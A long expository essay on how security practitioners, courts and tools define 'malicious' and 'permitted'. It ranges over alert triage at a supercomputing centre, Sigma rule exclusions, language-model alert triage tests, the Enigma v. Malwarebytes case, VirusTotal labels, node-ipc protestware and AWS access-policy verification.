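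To identify the benign triggers, the two analysts and the researchers went through the alerts category by category. They listed addresses whose alerts could be ignored, and sometimes asked users or administrators what a machine was for. About 2.7 million of the alerts came from security firms that the centre had engaged to test its defences. Most of these concerned Log4j, widely used software in which a serious flaw was discovered in late 2021. The researchers recognized the firms by their addresses, as the makers of CIC-IDS2017 had recognized their attackers, but these firms had agreements with the centre, and the same probes from a stranger would have been attempted attacks.

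Another 1.4 million alerts came from a rule meant to catch compromised machines. It fired whenever an outside domain name pointed to an inside address, which also happens when the centre hosts websites for partner organizations. Some old machines raised alerts because their encryption was weak. The team had decided that these machines were too difficult to change or safe to ignore, which is a judgment about how much risk the centre will accept.

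The 49 percent figure includes about 2.55 million notices of logging failures and similar events unrelated to attacks. Without them, the share of benign triggers would be about 31 percent. But Yang and colleagues counted only clear cases, so some of the unknown alerts are probably benign triggers too. The data also come from a single centre with an unusually open network, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

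An undocumented test can look like an attack. The most persistent "attacker" in the data was active on 573 days. The researchers found that a member of the security team had set up this scanner on an outside machine to test the automatic blocker and had not documented it. It resembles the innocent scan in Bellovin's joke about the evil bit, except that the blocker treated it as hostile the whole time.

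### True attacks that looked like logins

Even after a full investigation, the centre's analysts needed judgment to call something an "attack". The centre had 11 true attacks during the years that the alerts cover. In one of them, an internal account mined Bitcoin on the centre's computers, which Yang and colleagues describe as a violation of internal policy. Most users are there to run demanding calculations on the supercomputer, and this calculation was an attack because it broke the centre's rule about what its machines are for.

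Seven of the 11 attacks began when someone misused an existing account. Researchers log in to this centre from many countries, so a foreign login is not suspicious in itself. If the user had not turned on two-factor authentication, the team could hardly write a rule that separated the thief from the owner. Four of the 11 attacks produced no relevant alert. Account users noticed two of these, and the team learned of the other two from other people or tools.

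In another attack, in November 2021, someone logged in to a database with a username that had no password. The login was valid under the database's settings, and it raised no alert. The first alert came when the compromised machine contacted 250 outside computers within five seconds, and an analyst cut it off about three and a half hours later.

The analysts took 53 days on average to finish investigating each of the 28 attacks with usable dates. They often lacked records, because the centre deletes its detailed connection logs after two years and Zeek combines many scanning alerts into one. Deciding whether something was an attack, and what the attacker did, can therefore take weeks after somebody notices it.

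Yang and colleagues argue that two classes are too few for training detectors. Attempts and benign triggers look like attacks, so labeling them benign confuses a model, while labeling them malicious teaches it to raise unnecessary alarms. They recommend that datasets distinguish successful attacks from both, and that researchers test detectors on data in which attacks make up as little as 0.01 percent. This partly conflicts with the test by Engelen and colleagues, who put attempts in the benign class. Both choices are defensible because the teams had different goals. Engelen and colleagues wanted a detector for single connections, and Yang and colleagues wanted to save analysts' time.

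Yang and colleagues also propose a measurable proxy. They ranked alert types by rarity and summed the ranks for each machine and day. All three true attacks that they could test this way stood out as unusual. With so few attacks this is only a hint, but the method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what "malicious" means. An analyst still has to decide whether the most unusual cases are malicious.

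### One detection rule, two people

Many security teams write their rules in Sigma, a shared format that they can translate for different monitoring products. The largest public collection, SigmaHQ, includes a rule about certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates. Certutil can also encode any file as plain text. Administrators use this to pass files through systems that accept only text, and attackers use it to disguise data they are stealing.

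The rule reads the records that Windows makes when a program starts. It has three conditions:

- P1: the program's file name ends in certutil.exe.
- P2: the original name stored inside the program is CertUtil.exe, which catches a renamed copy.
- P3: the command contains "-encode".

The rule raises an alert if (P1 or P2) and P3. Its text includes a warning that it is general-purpose and that legitimate use will set it off.

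Suppose an administrator encodes a file called export.zip and sends it to a supplier. The next week, somebody who has stolen her password uses her computer to encode a different file with the same name and sends it to a competitor. The two records of the encoding show the same program, command and account, and differ only in the time. Any rule that doesn't use the time will therefore raise an alert for both records or for neither.

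*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, preprint, August 2026) describes five options for a team that grows tired of the alerts an administrator's work triggers. The team could stop the activity that triggers them, but the people who maintain the rule can rarely tell an administrator to stop using a tool. Rewriting the rule more precisely takes a lot of work and is often impossible, because the record may contain nothing that distinguishes the administrator from an attacker. Lowering the alerts' priority does not reduce their number, and deleting the rule means it no longer detects attackers. Adding an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not fire, takes little work and keeps the rest of the rule.

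The certutil rule has no exclusion in SigmaHQ, but a local team might add one. If the administrator always encodes files with a script called export.cmd, the team could define P4 as "a script named export.cmd started the program". The rule would then raise an alert if (P1 or P2) and P3 and not P4. The administrator would no longer trigger alerts, but neither would a thief who named his own script export.cmd.

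A Sigma rule is convenient for formal proof because it examines one record at a time and keeps no memory of earlier ones. Its text determines exactly which records raise an alert, so the undecidability that Cohen found in viruses does not arise. An engineer can prove that the new rule differs from the old one only on records that satisfy P4, but cannot prove that those records are harmless, because that depends on who names scripts export.cmd and why.

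### Exclusions that stay in place

An exclusion in SigmaHQ shows that the decision to suppress an alert can be sensible. One rule raises an alert when somebody deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. Defender's upgrades remove and re-create its tasks, so every upgrade raised an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer made the rule ignore accounts whose names end in a dollar sign, which Windows uses for machine accounts. A comment in the rule gives the reason, but the rule and the repository include no date or condition for reconsidering the exclusion.

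Dhananjeyan and Kumaran tracked such decisions through 8,234 revisions over nine years. Their program counts a revision as a new exclusion if the list of exceptions grew and the rule did not start to cover anything new. By this measure, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 wider.

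The preprint estimates that 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force three years after maintainers added them. The estimate uses Kaplan–Meier survival analysis, a method from medical research that accounts for exclusions too recent to observe for the full three years without treating them as either permanent or removed. Most removals happened within the first year. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran plausibly suggest that exclusions persist because people review a rule when it raises alerts, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have prompted a review.

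Many exclusions are also easy to exploit. An attacker could satisfy 64.1 percent of those that refer to a file path by giving an ordinary program a suitable file name, as the thief did with export.cmd. Another 33 percent require the attacker to write to a protected folder, which ordinary users cannot do. Maintainers did not seem to pay more attention where the stakes were higher. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones to cover an attack technique as on rules whose technique other rules also covered, although the first group had just 71 exclusions.

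Only one of the two researchers classified, by hand, the 120 revisions used to check the program, and those classifications confirmed about 83 percent of the exclusions it reported. SigmaHQ is also a public collection, and a working security centre might review its own exclusions more often. But many organizations build on SigmaHQ and receive its exclusions along with its rules. The maintainers' view of what is normal, which may come from one user's report about one product, then applies at sites that have never installed that product. Sommer and Paxson's point about differing sites therefore holds for written rules as well as for trained models.

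### Language models as alert readers

Several research groups are testing whether language models can take over triage, the first reading of alerts, in which an analyst either closes an alert or passes it on for investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day exercise, 225 of which belonged to an attack. The model receives one alert at a time and can search the surrounding logs before deciding. The paper compares five common ways of organizing such an investigation, including one in which the model reviews its own decision.

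All five methods did badly, missing between 40.4 and 70.2 percent of the attack alerts. When a model's searches found no related records, four of the five methods closed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts, although an empty search may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Self-review made the results worse. It corrected 16 wrong decisions in one method but turned 79 right ones into errors, and in another it corrected 25 but turned 132 into errors.

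Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one model proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14 percent for the other methods.

This is a large improvement, but the test contains few hard cases. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have caught nearly 98 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms, giving a higher F1 score than AIDA's 0.958. On a real website, ordinary visitors and broken links also cause failed requests. The labels again come from notes on the staged attack. Alerts that match a note count as attack-related,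 and all others count as benign. The benign alerts include 433 successful logins to an email server, although most of the serious attacks at the Illinois centre began with a valid account.

The models in this test could search the logs, but they had no list of approved scanners or old machines and nobody to ask. Tsegai and colleagues note that an analyst can dismiss a benign trigger only after checking the local context. People who do this work seem to agree. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organizations about what makes a good report on an alert. The resulting criteria include how well the report uses knowledge of the site, such as a machine's purpose and how the organization operates. A centre can write much of this down for a model to read, and Yang and colleagues recommend better records of permitted exceptions for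 human analysts too. But the scanner that ran for 573 days would still have looked like an attacker to any model until the colleague who set it up added it to the list of approved scanners.

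## Antivirus labels and the court case over whether "malicious" is a fact

The analysts who decide what counts as an attack on a network usually work for the organization that runs it, but antivirus companies make similar decisions for their customers. When an antivirus company lists a program as a threat, its software can block that program on every customer's computer, and the program's maker loses sales. In 2016 a company sued an antivirus company for listing its products as threats. The courts have since had to decide whether a security firm is stating a fact when it calls software malicious, which a jury could find to be false, or giving an opinion, which American law protects.

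Enigma Software Group and Malwarebytes are competitors. Both sell programs that scan computers for malware, and both gave away a limited version to attract buyers. Enigma's main product, SpyHunter 4, scanned a computer for free and then showed a "Buy Now" link to the version that removed what the scan had found. For eight years, Malwarebytes' scanner did not flag SpyHunter.

### The same program before and after October 5, 2016

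Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, has handled the case since a New York court transferred it to him in 2017. Davila (2024), in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*, gives the dates as Enigma alleged them. On October 5, 2016, Malwarebytes revised its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs", or PUPs, programs that it doesn't class as malware but thinks many users would rather not have. Its scanner then began to list SpyHunter 4 and RegHunter 2, an Enigma privacy tool, as PUPs and as threats, and to quarantine them, which stopped them from running. Enigma sued two days later. After the revision, the scanner would have quarantined a copy of SpyHunter that had passed a scan on October 4, even though the copy had not changed.

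Enigma explained the label as retaliation. Clifton (2023) recounts in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* that Enigma had already sued Bleeping Computer, a software review website, and subpoenaed Malwarebytes for evidence. Enigma alleged that the site posed as independent while earning commissions from Malwarebytes. Malwarebytes said it had classed Enigma's programs as "scareware", software that finds harmless files and browser cookies and uses alarming graphics to convince people that something is wrong.

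Judge Patrick Bumatay, who dissented from Clifton's ruling, quoted the criteria Malwarebytes had published. The table shortens them and adds what someone would need to apply each one.

| Criterion | What a checker would need |
|---|---|
| Obtrusive, misleading or deceptive advertising, branding or search practices | The adverts, and a view on what misleads people |
| Excessive or deceptive distribution or bundling | The installers that carry the program, and a limit for "excessive" |
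| Aggressive or deceptive behaviour, especially around purchases | The sales screens and billing records, and a view on what is aggressive |
| Unwarranted or excessive changes to system settings | A test run, and a view on which changes the program needed |
| Difficulty in uninstalling | A test run, and a limit for "difficulty" |
| Mostly negative feedback from users | A count of reviews, and a choice of which reviews to count |
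| A worse user experience | Users' opinions |
| Other practices that users generally regard as scareware, adware and the like | Users' opinions of other programs |

Nobody could settle any of these criteria from the file alone. The ones about settings and uninstalling come closest, because a tester can run the program on an isolated machine and list every setting it changes and every file it leaves behind. An engineer could turn either into an exact rule, for example that no part of the program may still be running after the user removes it and restarts the computer. Reviews are easy to count, but they describe users' reactions, and a rival could write some of them.

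Malwarebytes also reserved the right to list a program with questionable behaviour that did not fit the criteria neatly ("In other words, we use our judgment"), and to change the criteria without notice. It admitted that it sometimes made mistakes and gave an address for appeals. These are sensible terms for a firm whose opponents read its rules. Malwarebytes had presented its new criteria as a response to developers who worked around the old ones, the kind of evasion that Cohen had warned about. But the terms also allow it to list a program that passes every published test.

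In December 2016 Enigma released a "Countermeasure", an alternative installer for SpyHunter that disabled Malwarebytes' products. Each company's software was now disabling the other's, like the two rival security programs that Kramer's formal definition would have counted as malware. Malwarebytes responded by blocking every web address under enigmasoftware.com with the notice "Malicious Website Blocked". Malwarebytes later stopped the blocking, which Enigma took as an admission.

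### Who decides what is objectionable

Malwarebytes first relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which gives internet services and makers of filtering software some immunity from lawsuits. *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment on Clifton's ruling, quotes the provision covering good-faith action to restrict material "that the provider or user considers to be" objectionable. Under that wording, the provider's own view is enough, whether or not the material really is objectionable. Such a predicate would be easy to put into a specification, because a record of the provider's decision would settle it. Davila accepted Malwarebytes's argument in November 2017 and dismissed the case.

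The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed him in September 2019 by two votes to one. According to MediaPost's *Anti-Malware Company Must Face Suit For Blocking 'SpyHunter,' Court Rules*, Judge Mary Schroeder wrote that the immunity does not extend to "blocking a competitor's program for anticompetitive reasons". She reasoned that Congress had wanted a competitive market and that users trust a filter to block what they would want blocked. She accepted that "objectionable" was broad enough to cover malware and adware, software that displays advertisements, but she made an exception based on the reason for the blocking. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because she found nothing in the statute about competitors and thought that if Congress had written the law too broadly, the court had no authority to correct it.

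After this ruling, two companies could put the same label on the same program and only one of them would be immune, because their motives differed. Neither the file nor the label shows the motive. Enigma's allegation of a bad motive, which Malwarebytes denied, was enough to send the case back to Davila.

The court also suggested that companies must block material based on its content, not on who produced it. Tushnet, a law professor who writes about advertising law, asked what would happen to a provider that screens everything from a source because the source has produced objectionable material before. Security teams do this routinely. The automatic blocker at the Illinois supercomputing centre, for example, blocked addresses. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2020.

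### From opinion in 2021 to fact in 2023

With the immunity gone, Enigma's main claim was false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. To win, it would have to show that Malwarebytes had made a false statement of fact in a commercial advertisement, that the statement tended to deceive a substantial part of its audience, that the deception was likely to affect what people bought, that the statement had entered interstate commerce, and that it had harmed or would harm Enigma. In 2021 Davila dismissed the case again because he considered the labels opinions. Malwarebytes announced the victory as a "Final Ruling" and quoted his reasoning that its users knew why it labeled a program a PUP, since it disclosed its criteria, and that they could release the program from quarantine if they disagreed.

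The Ninth Circuit revived most of the case on June 2, 2023, again by two votes to one. At this stage judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask only whether it could win on those facts. Clifton and Judge Miller Baker, who joined him, therefore ruled only that Enigma should have the chance to prove SpyHunter was harmless.

Clifton argues that although "malicious" can mean many things, a reasonable customer will take it to mean malware when a company whose business is finding malware applies it to a program. To define malware, he quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, whose definition requires an intent to disrupt or damage, and a legal dictionary, whose definition requires access without authorization for the purpose of impairing a system. He condenses the two into software created to gain unauthorized access to a computer "for some nefarious purpose", and sees no compelling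 reason why a court could not determine objectively whether a program fits that definition.

Clifton compares the question with an earlier case, *Ariix v. NutriSearch*, about a guide to nutritional supplements. The guide rated products with up to five stars based on 18 criteria, and it gave some manufacturers a "Medal of Achievement" for complying with federal manufacturing standards and having an approved laboratory certify their labels. The court had held that the stars were an opinion, because somebody had to choose the criteria, and that the medal was a statement of fact, because a company either met the two conditions or did not. Clifton treats "malicious" and "threat" as statements of fact, like the medal. "Potentially unwanted program" is too vague to be a fact, so that label dropped out of the false advertising claim. He also argues that judges are not security experts and should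 not decide, before hearing any evidence, that the words have no settled meaning in the field.

Bumatay thinks that all three labels are matters of opinion. He sees software features as a spectrum, with no line at which a program becomes a threat. Enigma had offered definitions to show that the field agreed on what a threat is, but he found at least 20 definitions of "threat" in a single NIST glossary. An international standard that Enigma cited defines a threat as a potential cause of an "unwanted incident", which leaves open what counts as unwanted. Enigma defined a malicious website as one that is harmful and can be disruptive. Bumatay answered that one teacher may call a child disruptive when another would call the same child playful. Malwarebytes considered the Countermeasure page harmful, but Enigma said that it only gave customers a choice.

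His best example is adware. It often arrives with free programs, and users agree to it in terms and conditions they may not have read. It can slow a computer and expose private data, but it pays for software people like and sometimes shows them advertisements they find useful. Clifton had included adware in his list of the forms malware can take. Bumatay replied that people will disagree about whether its purpose is nefarious even if they know everything about how it works. He added that one can always say that green either is or is not the best colour, but this does not make it a question of fact.

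Each judge seems right about a different part of the definition. Whether somebody wrote a program in order to damage computers is a fact about that person, and courts decide questions of intent in every fraud trial. Intent may be hard to prove, and the program's code may not reveal it, but two honest people with the same evidence would usually agree. Ransomware fits this part of the definition. Bumatay goes too far when he treats the need for judgment as proof that no fact is involved. "Nefarious" is different because, with adware, the two sides can agree that the author's purpose is to earn money from advertisements and still disagree about whether that is wrong.

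Clifton's definition also fits the dispute badly. Enigma's customers had installed SpyHunter themselves, and Malwarebytes objected that it frightened people into paying. If "threat" means a program that breaks into computers, Enigma should win easily. Malwarebytes' user guide, however, defines PUPs as a class of "non-malware" and explains that some threats are not malicious, which makes the label close to true by definition. But the default setting treated PUPs as malware. An engineer could prove that the scanner labels a program a threat exactly when it appears on one of the company's lists, and the proof would hold under either meaning of "threat".

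### What critics made of it, and what happened next

Tushnet, in *The fact/opinion divide*, shares the doubts about adware but thinks Bumatay missed the point of false advertising law. Enigma's customers had complained that Malwarebytes was detecting SpyHunter as malware, and Bumatay discounted these complaints, arguing that the customers' words could not make Malwarebytes liable. Tushnet replies that whether a statement is misleading depends on what customers understand it to mean.

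The *Harvard Law Review* commentator is uneasy about both opinions. Bumatay's approach would bring automated judgments closer to full protection as speech, with no obvious limit that would exclude chatbots. Clifton's approach leaves security companies liable for borderline decisions, so they may let real threats through. The commentator also says the ruling may establish little more than a narrow rule that a company may not filter out its competitors' products.

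The harshest criticism came from Goldman (2023) in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*. Goldman, a law professor who has followed the case for years, noted that the deciding vote came from a visiting judge and expected Davila to dismiss the suit a third time.

On June 6, 2024, Davila refused Malwarebytes' request and let the false advertising claim go ahead. He had to decide whether a label inside a product can be an advertisement. In a footnote, he called the legal test circular, since a commercial advertisement requires commercial speech and one sign of commercial speech is that it is an advertisement. He found that the point fell "slightly" in Enigma's favour. Malwarebytes gave away a trial version, and its results screen showed the word "threats" near a button marked "Upgrade Now". Enigma also alleged that it had received hundreds of complaints from people who took the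 labels to mean malware, and that customers had cancelled orders and asked for refunds. Malwarebytes pointed to a web page from August 2016 that explained its terms, but Davila considered it too early to judge whether such explanations had worked.

Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, objects that the same labels appear in the paid version, which customers use after the sale. This would mean either that a company can advertise falsely to someone who has already bought the product, or that an identical label changes its legal status when the customer pays. He predicts that most antivirus firms will never again flag a rival's product, even when it deserves it. He offers no figures for this guess, but firms do have an incentive to avoid flagging rivals, because doing so may now lead to years of litigation, while wrongly failing to flag a rival's product is unlikely to make the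 rival sue.

When Davila ruled, the suit was almost eight years old, and every decision in it had concerned what Enigma could try to prove. He gave Malwarebytes two weeks to file its answer to the complaint. No court had yet examined what SpyHunter did on a computer. If a jury ever decides whether "threat" was false, much will depend on what ordinary users took the word to mean in 2016, which an expert could not learn from the program's code.

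### Sixty-five engines and one file

If malware is a yes-or-no matter, as Clifton holds, security firms should mostly agree about the same file, and where they disagree, some of them are wrong. Anyone can compare their verdicts on VirusTotal, a Google service that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus engines and shows each engine's result. Researchers rely heavily on these results to label files for training and testing detectors.

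For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues reviewed 115 academic papers that relied on VirusTotal and collected daily verdicts from 65 engines on more than 14,000 files for a year. The engines often disagreed, and they changed their verdicts over time. Many researchers deal with this by setting a threshold, such as counting a file as malicious if at least five engines flag it. Zhu and colleagues found that a well-chosen threshold makes labels more stable. Hand-picked "trusted" engines did not always perform well. Some groups of engines gave strongly correlated verdicts, so five detections may amount to fewer than five independent judgments.

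Disagreement alone does not refute Clifton. An engine that doesn't recognize a new piece of ransomware may label it clean on Monday and malicious on Thursday, even though the vendor's opinion of ransomware has not changed. Zhu and colleagues were also able to check some of the files by hand, which would make no sense if there were never a right answer. But a firm may leave a file unflagged because it has examined the file and finds its behaviour acceptable, and the verdict alone does not show whether the firm failed to recognize the file or applied a different policy.

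A detection threshold hides the difference between "malicious" and "potentially unwanted." Suppose seven of the 65 engines flag a program. A researcher who requires five detections will label it malicious, and one who requires ten will label it benign. Both can prove that their software counted correctly. If some of the seven flagged the program only as potentially unwanted, the first researcher has turned what the Ninth Circuit calls an opinion into a factual label for training a detector. The count is still a useful proxy, especially for files that nearly all engines flag or nearly all pass.

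### A maintainer who attacked his own users

Clifton's definition assumes an outsider who gains access without permission, but in the node-ipc case the code came from the package's own maintainer. Node-ipc is a JavaScript package that lets programs exchange messages, and many other projects include it automatically. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, the maintainer, Brandon Nozaki Miller, published versions 10.1.1 and 10.1.2 with a new function. It looked up the location of the computer's internet address and, if it was in Russia or Belarus, overwrote the user's files with a heart symbol.

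Miller soon removed that code. Later versions instead included another of his packages, peacenotwar, which placed a text file on the user's desktop with a message about the war. He openly described it as a non-destructive protest and a demonstration of why developers should control which packages they use.

The public catalogues treated the two differently. In the CVE list, the standard register of security flaws, the entry calls the code in the first versions malicious but describes what peacenotwar adds only as potentially undesired behaviour. GitHub's database of security advisories files the first versions under embedded malicious code. Some commentators preferred the new word "protestware", which identifies the motive but leaves open whether the act was wrong.

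The file-wiping versions are clearly malicious under most definitions, because Miller meant to destroy data and the people who lost it had not agreed to that. They fit Clifton's formula less neatly. Miller was entitled to publish new versions, and users' own tools fetched and ran his code, so it is debatable whether his access was unauthorized. The text file is harder to classify, even though everyone can see what the code does and why he wrote it. A developer in Moscow who finds the message on her desktop may call it malicious, and a developer in Kyiv may call it the least a maintainer could do, without either being wrong about the facts.

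A formal proof that the package came unaltered from its maintainer would have made no difference here, because it would have been correct for every version. Such a proof is useful, since attackers often steal maintainers' accounts or tamper with packages in transit, but in this case the danger came from the legitimate maintainer. A rule that let node-ipc write only inside its own folder would have worked better. It would have kept both the hearts and the message out of the user's files, and an engineer could have proved that the system enforced it without anyone having to call Miller malicious. Some packages would need an exception, just as a behavioural virus detector has to make exceptions for compilers.

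## Access policies: what a proof about permissions leaves open

The rule that would have kept node-ipc inside its own folder is a small access policy, a machine-readable set of rules about which accounts may do what to which resources. "Permitted" is easier to define exactly than "malicious", because a system's owner can define it with a list of allowed requests.

Suppose a university course keeps its exam and the answers online. Students may read the exam, and teaching assistants may read both files. As a set of triples, each consisting of an account, an action and a resource, the policy P is:

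| Account | Action | Resource |
|---|---|---|
| students | read | Exam.pdf |
| assistants | read | Exam.pdf |
| assistants | read | Answer.pdf |

The property to check is that every action (*s*, *a*, *r*) the system performs is in P. An engineer proves this property by showing that every code path that opens a file first looks up the request in P and stops if the request isn't there.

This proof holds whether or not P is a good policy. Let M be the set of triples that the people in charge of the course would approve today. They want every action to be in M, but the proof shows only that every action is in P. It guarantees what they want only if P contains nothing outside M, and in most organizations P is the only written record of M.

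### Translating a policy into logic

A large organization cannot list its triples one by one. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has a trillion possible account numbers, and a request can come from any of 2 to the power of 128 internet addresses. Its customers therefore write policies as general rules. AWS refuses every request by default, an "allow" statement overrides that default, and a "deny" statement overrides any "allow". Statements can include wildcards, such as an asterisk that stands for any text, and conditions, such as which network a request comes from. It can be hard to work out what several such statements permit together.

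Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, the tool Amazon built to work this out. Zelkova turns a policy into a logical formula about a request's account *p*, action *a* and resource *r*. The formula is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows. Their example is a course like the one above, whose policy X becomes:

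(*p* = students and *a* = read and *r* = Exam.pdf) or (*p* = assistants and *a* = read and (*r* = Exam.pdf or *r* = Answer.pdf))

A second policy, Y, lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers:

(*a* = read and *r* is in the folder) and not (*p* = students and *a* = read and *r* = Answer.pdf)

To compare them, Zelkova passes the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Here the solver proves that no request satisfies X without also satisfying Y, so Y allows everything X does. It also finds many requests that only Y allows. Under Y, students can read the class roster, and anyone on the internet can read the answers, including a student who uses an account outside the "students" group.

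The same method shows whether an outsider can reach a resource. The solver looks for a request from outside that the policy allows, and if there is none, it has ruled out every possible outsider. Checks that only search a policy's text for suspicious wildcards can't do this. In one of the paper's examples, a message queue should accept messages only from a source called "mytopic". One version of the policy puts the prefix "ForAllValues" on the condition, which changes its meaning to "if the request names a source, the source is mytopic". A request that names no source meets that condition, so anybody can send messages to the queue. Zelkova correctly reports the queue as open to the world, even though the policy's text contains a restriction.

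Wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice Zelkova answered 99 percent of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. In 2018 AWS services were already calling it a few million to tens of millions of times a day. If the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something Zelkova cannot handle, it returns "unknown". Zelkova's proofs are probably the most widely used formal proofs about permissions, and they fit the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues quite well. The world model is the meaning of AWS's policy language, the specification is a second policy that sets an upper limit, and the solver is the verifier.

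Someone still has to choose the upper limit. In the paper's example, the university's administrator and its security lead decide that people may read the department's files only from a private network the university owns, because they trust requests from there. Being on that network is a proxy for belonging to the university. The rule would admit a visitor on the network and shut out a professor working from a hotel.

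AWS also had to define "public" so that it could warn customers whose files were open to everyone. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), the definition had to work without further information from the customer. It assumes that a policy normally names a limited number of trusted parties, such as particular accounts or networks, and treats any access beyond them as public. This is a reasonable guess about what most customers want, but counting each internet address as a separate party can make a policy look public when it covers only one office, because a single office may use thousands of addresses.

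### A finding about one outside account

Many customers could not have written the questions for Zelkova. In *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, Backes, Berrueco and colleagues concede that users ultimately want to ask "is my policy correct?", which has been a problem for formal methods since their invention. They replaced that question with "who has access?". IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019, uses Zelkova to produce a short list of findings, each describing a kind of request that the policy allows.

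It starts with the broadest possible description, "anyone", and checks whether the policy allows some request that no narrower description would cover. If it does, that description becomes a finding. If not, the program tries the narrower ones. For a policy that mentions two networks and two organizations, there are nine combinations to consider, because a request may also come from some other network or organization. The paper's sample policy allows five of them, which the method reduces to three findings:

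- requests from network A
- requests from organization 2
- requests from network B that also come from organization 1

Together the findings cover every request the policy allows, but a single finding can also include requests the policy refuses, such as those from organization 2 that arrive through network B. So a finding proves that some access of that kind is possible, and a policy with no findings allows no access of the kind being checked. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues randomly sampled 1,387 policies in use and tested the method on the 165 complicated ones. For all but one of those, the method took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on average.

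Suppose a university's computer science department pays a contractor to mark exams, and its policy lets his AWS account read the course folder. An administrator turns on Access Analyzer and chooses a "zone of trust", which can be a single account or a whole organization. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that any sharing inside this zone "is considered safe" and produces no finding about external access. If she chooses the whole university, the tool reports the contractor's access because his account is outside the zone, but it won't report that another department's accounts can read the exam answers unless she also pays for a separate check on internal access.

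The finding describes only the policy. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the tool does not check logs to see whether the outside account has ever opened the files. It has no information about who owns the account or who works there. In the rare cases where it cannot determine whether a policy lets an outsider in, it reports access anyway, because AWS prefers a false alarm to a missed risk.

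The administrator must now decide whether the department meant to give this access. If it did not, she edits the policy, and the finding changes to "Resolved" after the next analysis, which can take up to 30 minutes. If it did, AWS's *Archive IAM Access Analyzer findings* tells her to archive the finding, which removes it from the active list. Gacek, in *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, describes this as the reverse of ordinary verification, in which customers must first write down what they intend. With Access Analyzer, they look at what is true of their policy and pick out what they intended. Gacek worked on the tool at Amazon, so he has reason to favour it, but his argument is sound because people are much better at recognizing that account 111122223333 belongs to their exam marker than at writing a formula that covers only him.

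She can also write a rule that automatically archives similar findings in future. AWS gives the example of a company's auditor, who works from the company's security account and has read-only access to all its accounts. *AWS's Archive rules* explains how to keep such a rule from also archiving new findings about public access.

### After the contract ends

The contractor finishes marking in June, and his contract ends. Nobody changes the policy, so in September he can read the new exam before the students sit it.

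All the proofs remain valid. The system still performs only actions in P, since P still contains his triple. Zelkova would still correctly show that account 111122223333 is the only outsider that can read the folder. Access Analyzer issues no new finding, because it issues one for each instance of sharing and another only if the permissions or conditions change. The finding that would have warned the administrator is in the archive, where she put it in the spring for a good reason. The exclusions in detection rules last so long for much the same reason. Hacking law determines whether the contractor would also break the law by opening the exam.

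The department could have avoided this by adding a date condition to the policy, which AWS's policy language allows, so that the permission expired on June 30. But if the department dismisses him in May or extends the work to August, somebody has to remember to change the date. AWS can also report roles and passwords inside a customer's organization that nobody has used for a chosen number of days. This helps find forgotten accounts, but it doesn't catch a former contractor who keeps signing in, and it may list an emergency account that is rarely used but still needed.

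A more thorough remedy would connect the policy to the personnel system, so that access depends on a current contract. The property would then be that every action is in P and that the account's owner has a contract on file. It would still be provable, but its value would depend on the file's accuracy. *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (TIGTA, 2024), a Treasury audit, compared the personnel system at the American tax agency, the IRS, with the contracts themselves. Of 18,454 contractor employees listed as active in April 2023, 1,821, or 10 percent, were no longer on any ongoing contract, so a login rule tied to that system would have let them all in.

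The auditors found that only 15 of them, about 1 percent of those they could check, had live network access in October 2023, though 12 of the 15 could reach systems with sensitive data such as tax records. The auditors could not check access for another 299 people because the IRS could not find the identification numbers it uses to track contractors.

The errors came from paperwork. When a contractor leaves, the employer is supposed to notify an IRS official within a day. The official fills in a checklist, collects the identity card, and asks for the person's access to be removed. In 12 of 20 departures that the auditors examined, the official had not completed these steps or had documented only some of them. The IRS began a clean-up, but by January 2024 it had corrected only about half of the records in the auditors' sample. It has since turned on a feature that emails the official 30, 60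 and 90 days before a contract ends, though the official still has to act on the email.

The IRS and the auditors sometimes disagreed about the facts too. The IRS said some of the people who still had its laptops had moved to another active contract, but it could not produce a record of this, and the auditors did not accept the claim.

### How much access people have by mistake

More recent evidence suggests that permissions often exceed what anyone meant to give. The difficulty is deciding what to compare them with.

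Researchers can judge a program's permissions by what its code needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) does this for 789 serverless applications, small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. The developer of each one writes a policy for what it may access. The paper introduces PrivLess, a tool that compares this policy with the permissions the application needs. It found excess permissions in 47.7 percent of the applications. In 18.8 percent, the excess included a means of gaining further permissions. Twelve applications had unused permissions that could help someone evade security monitoring.

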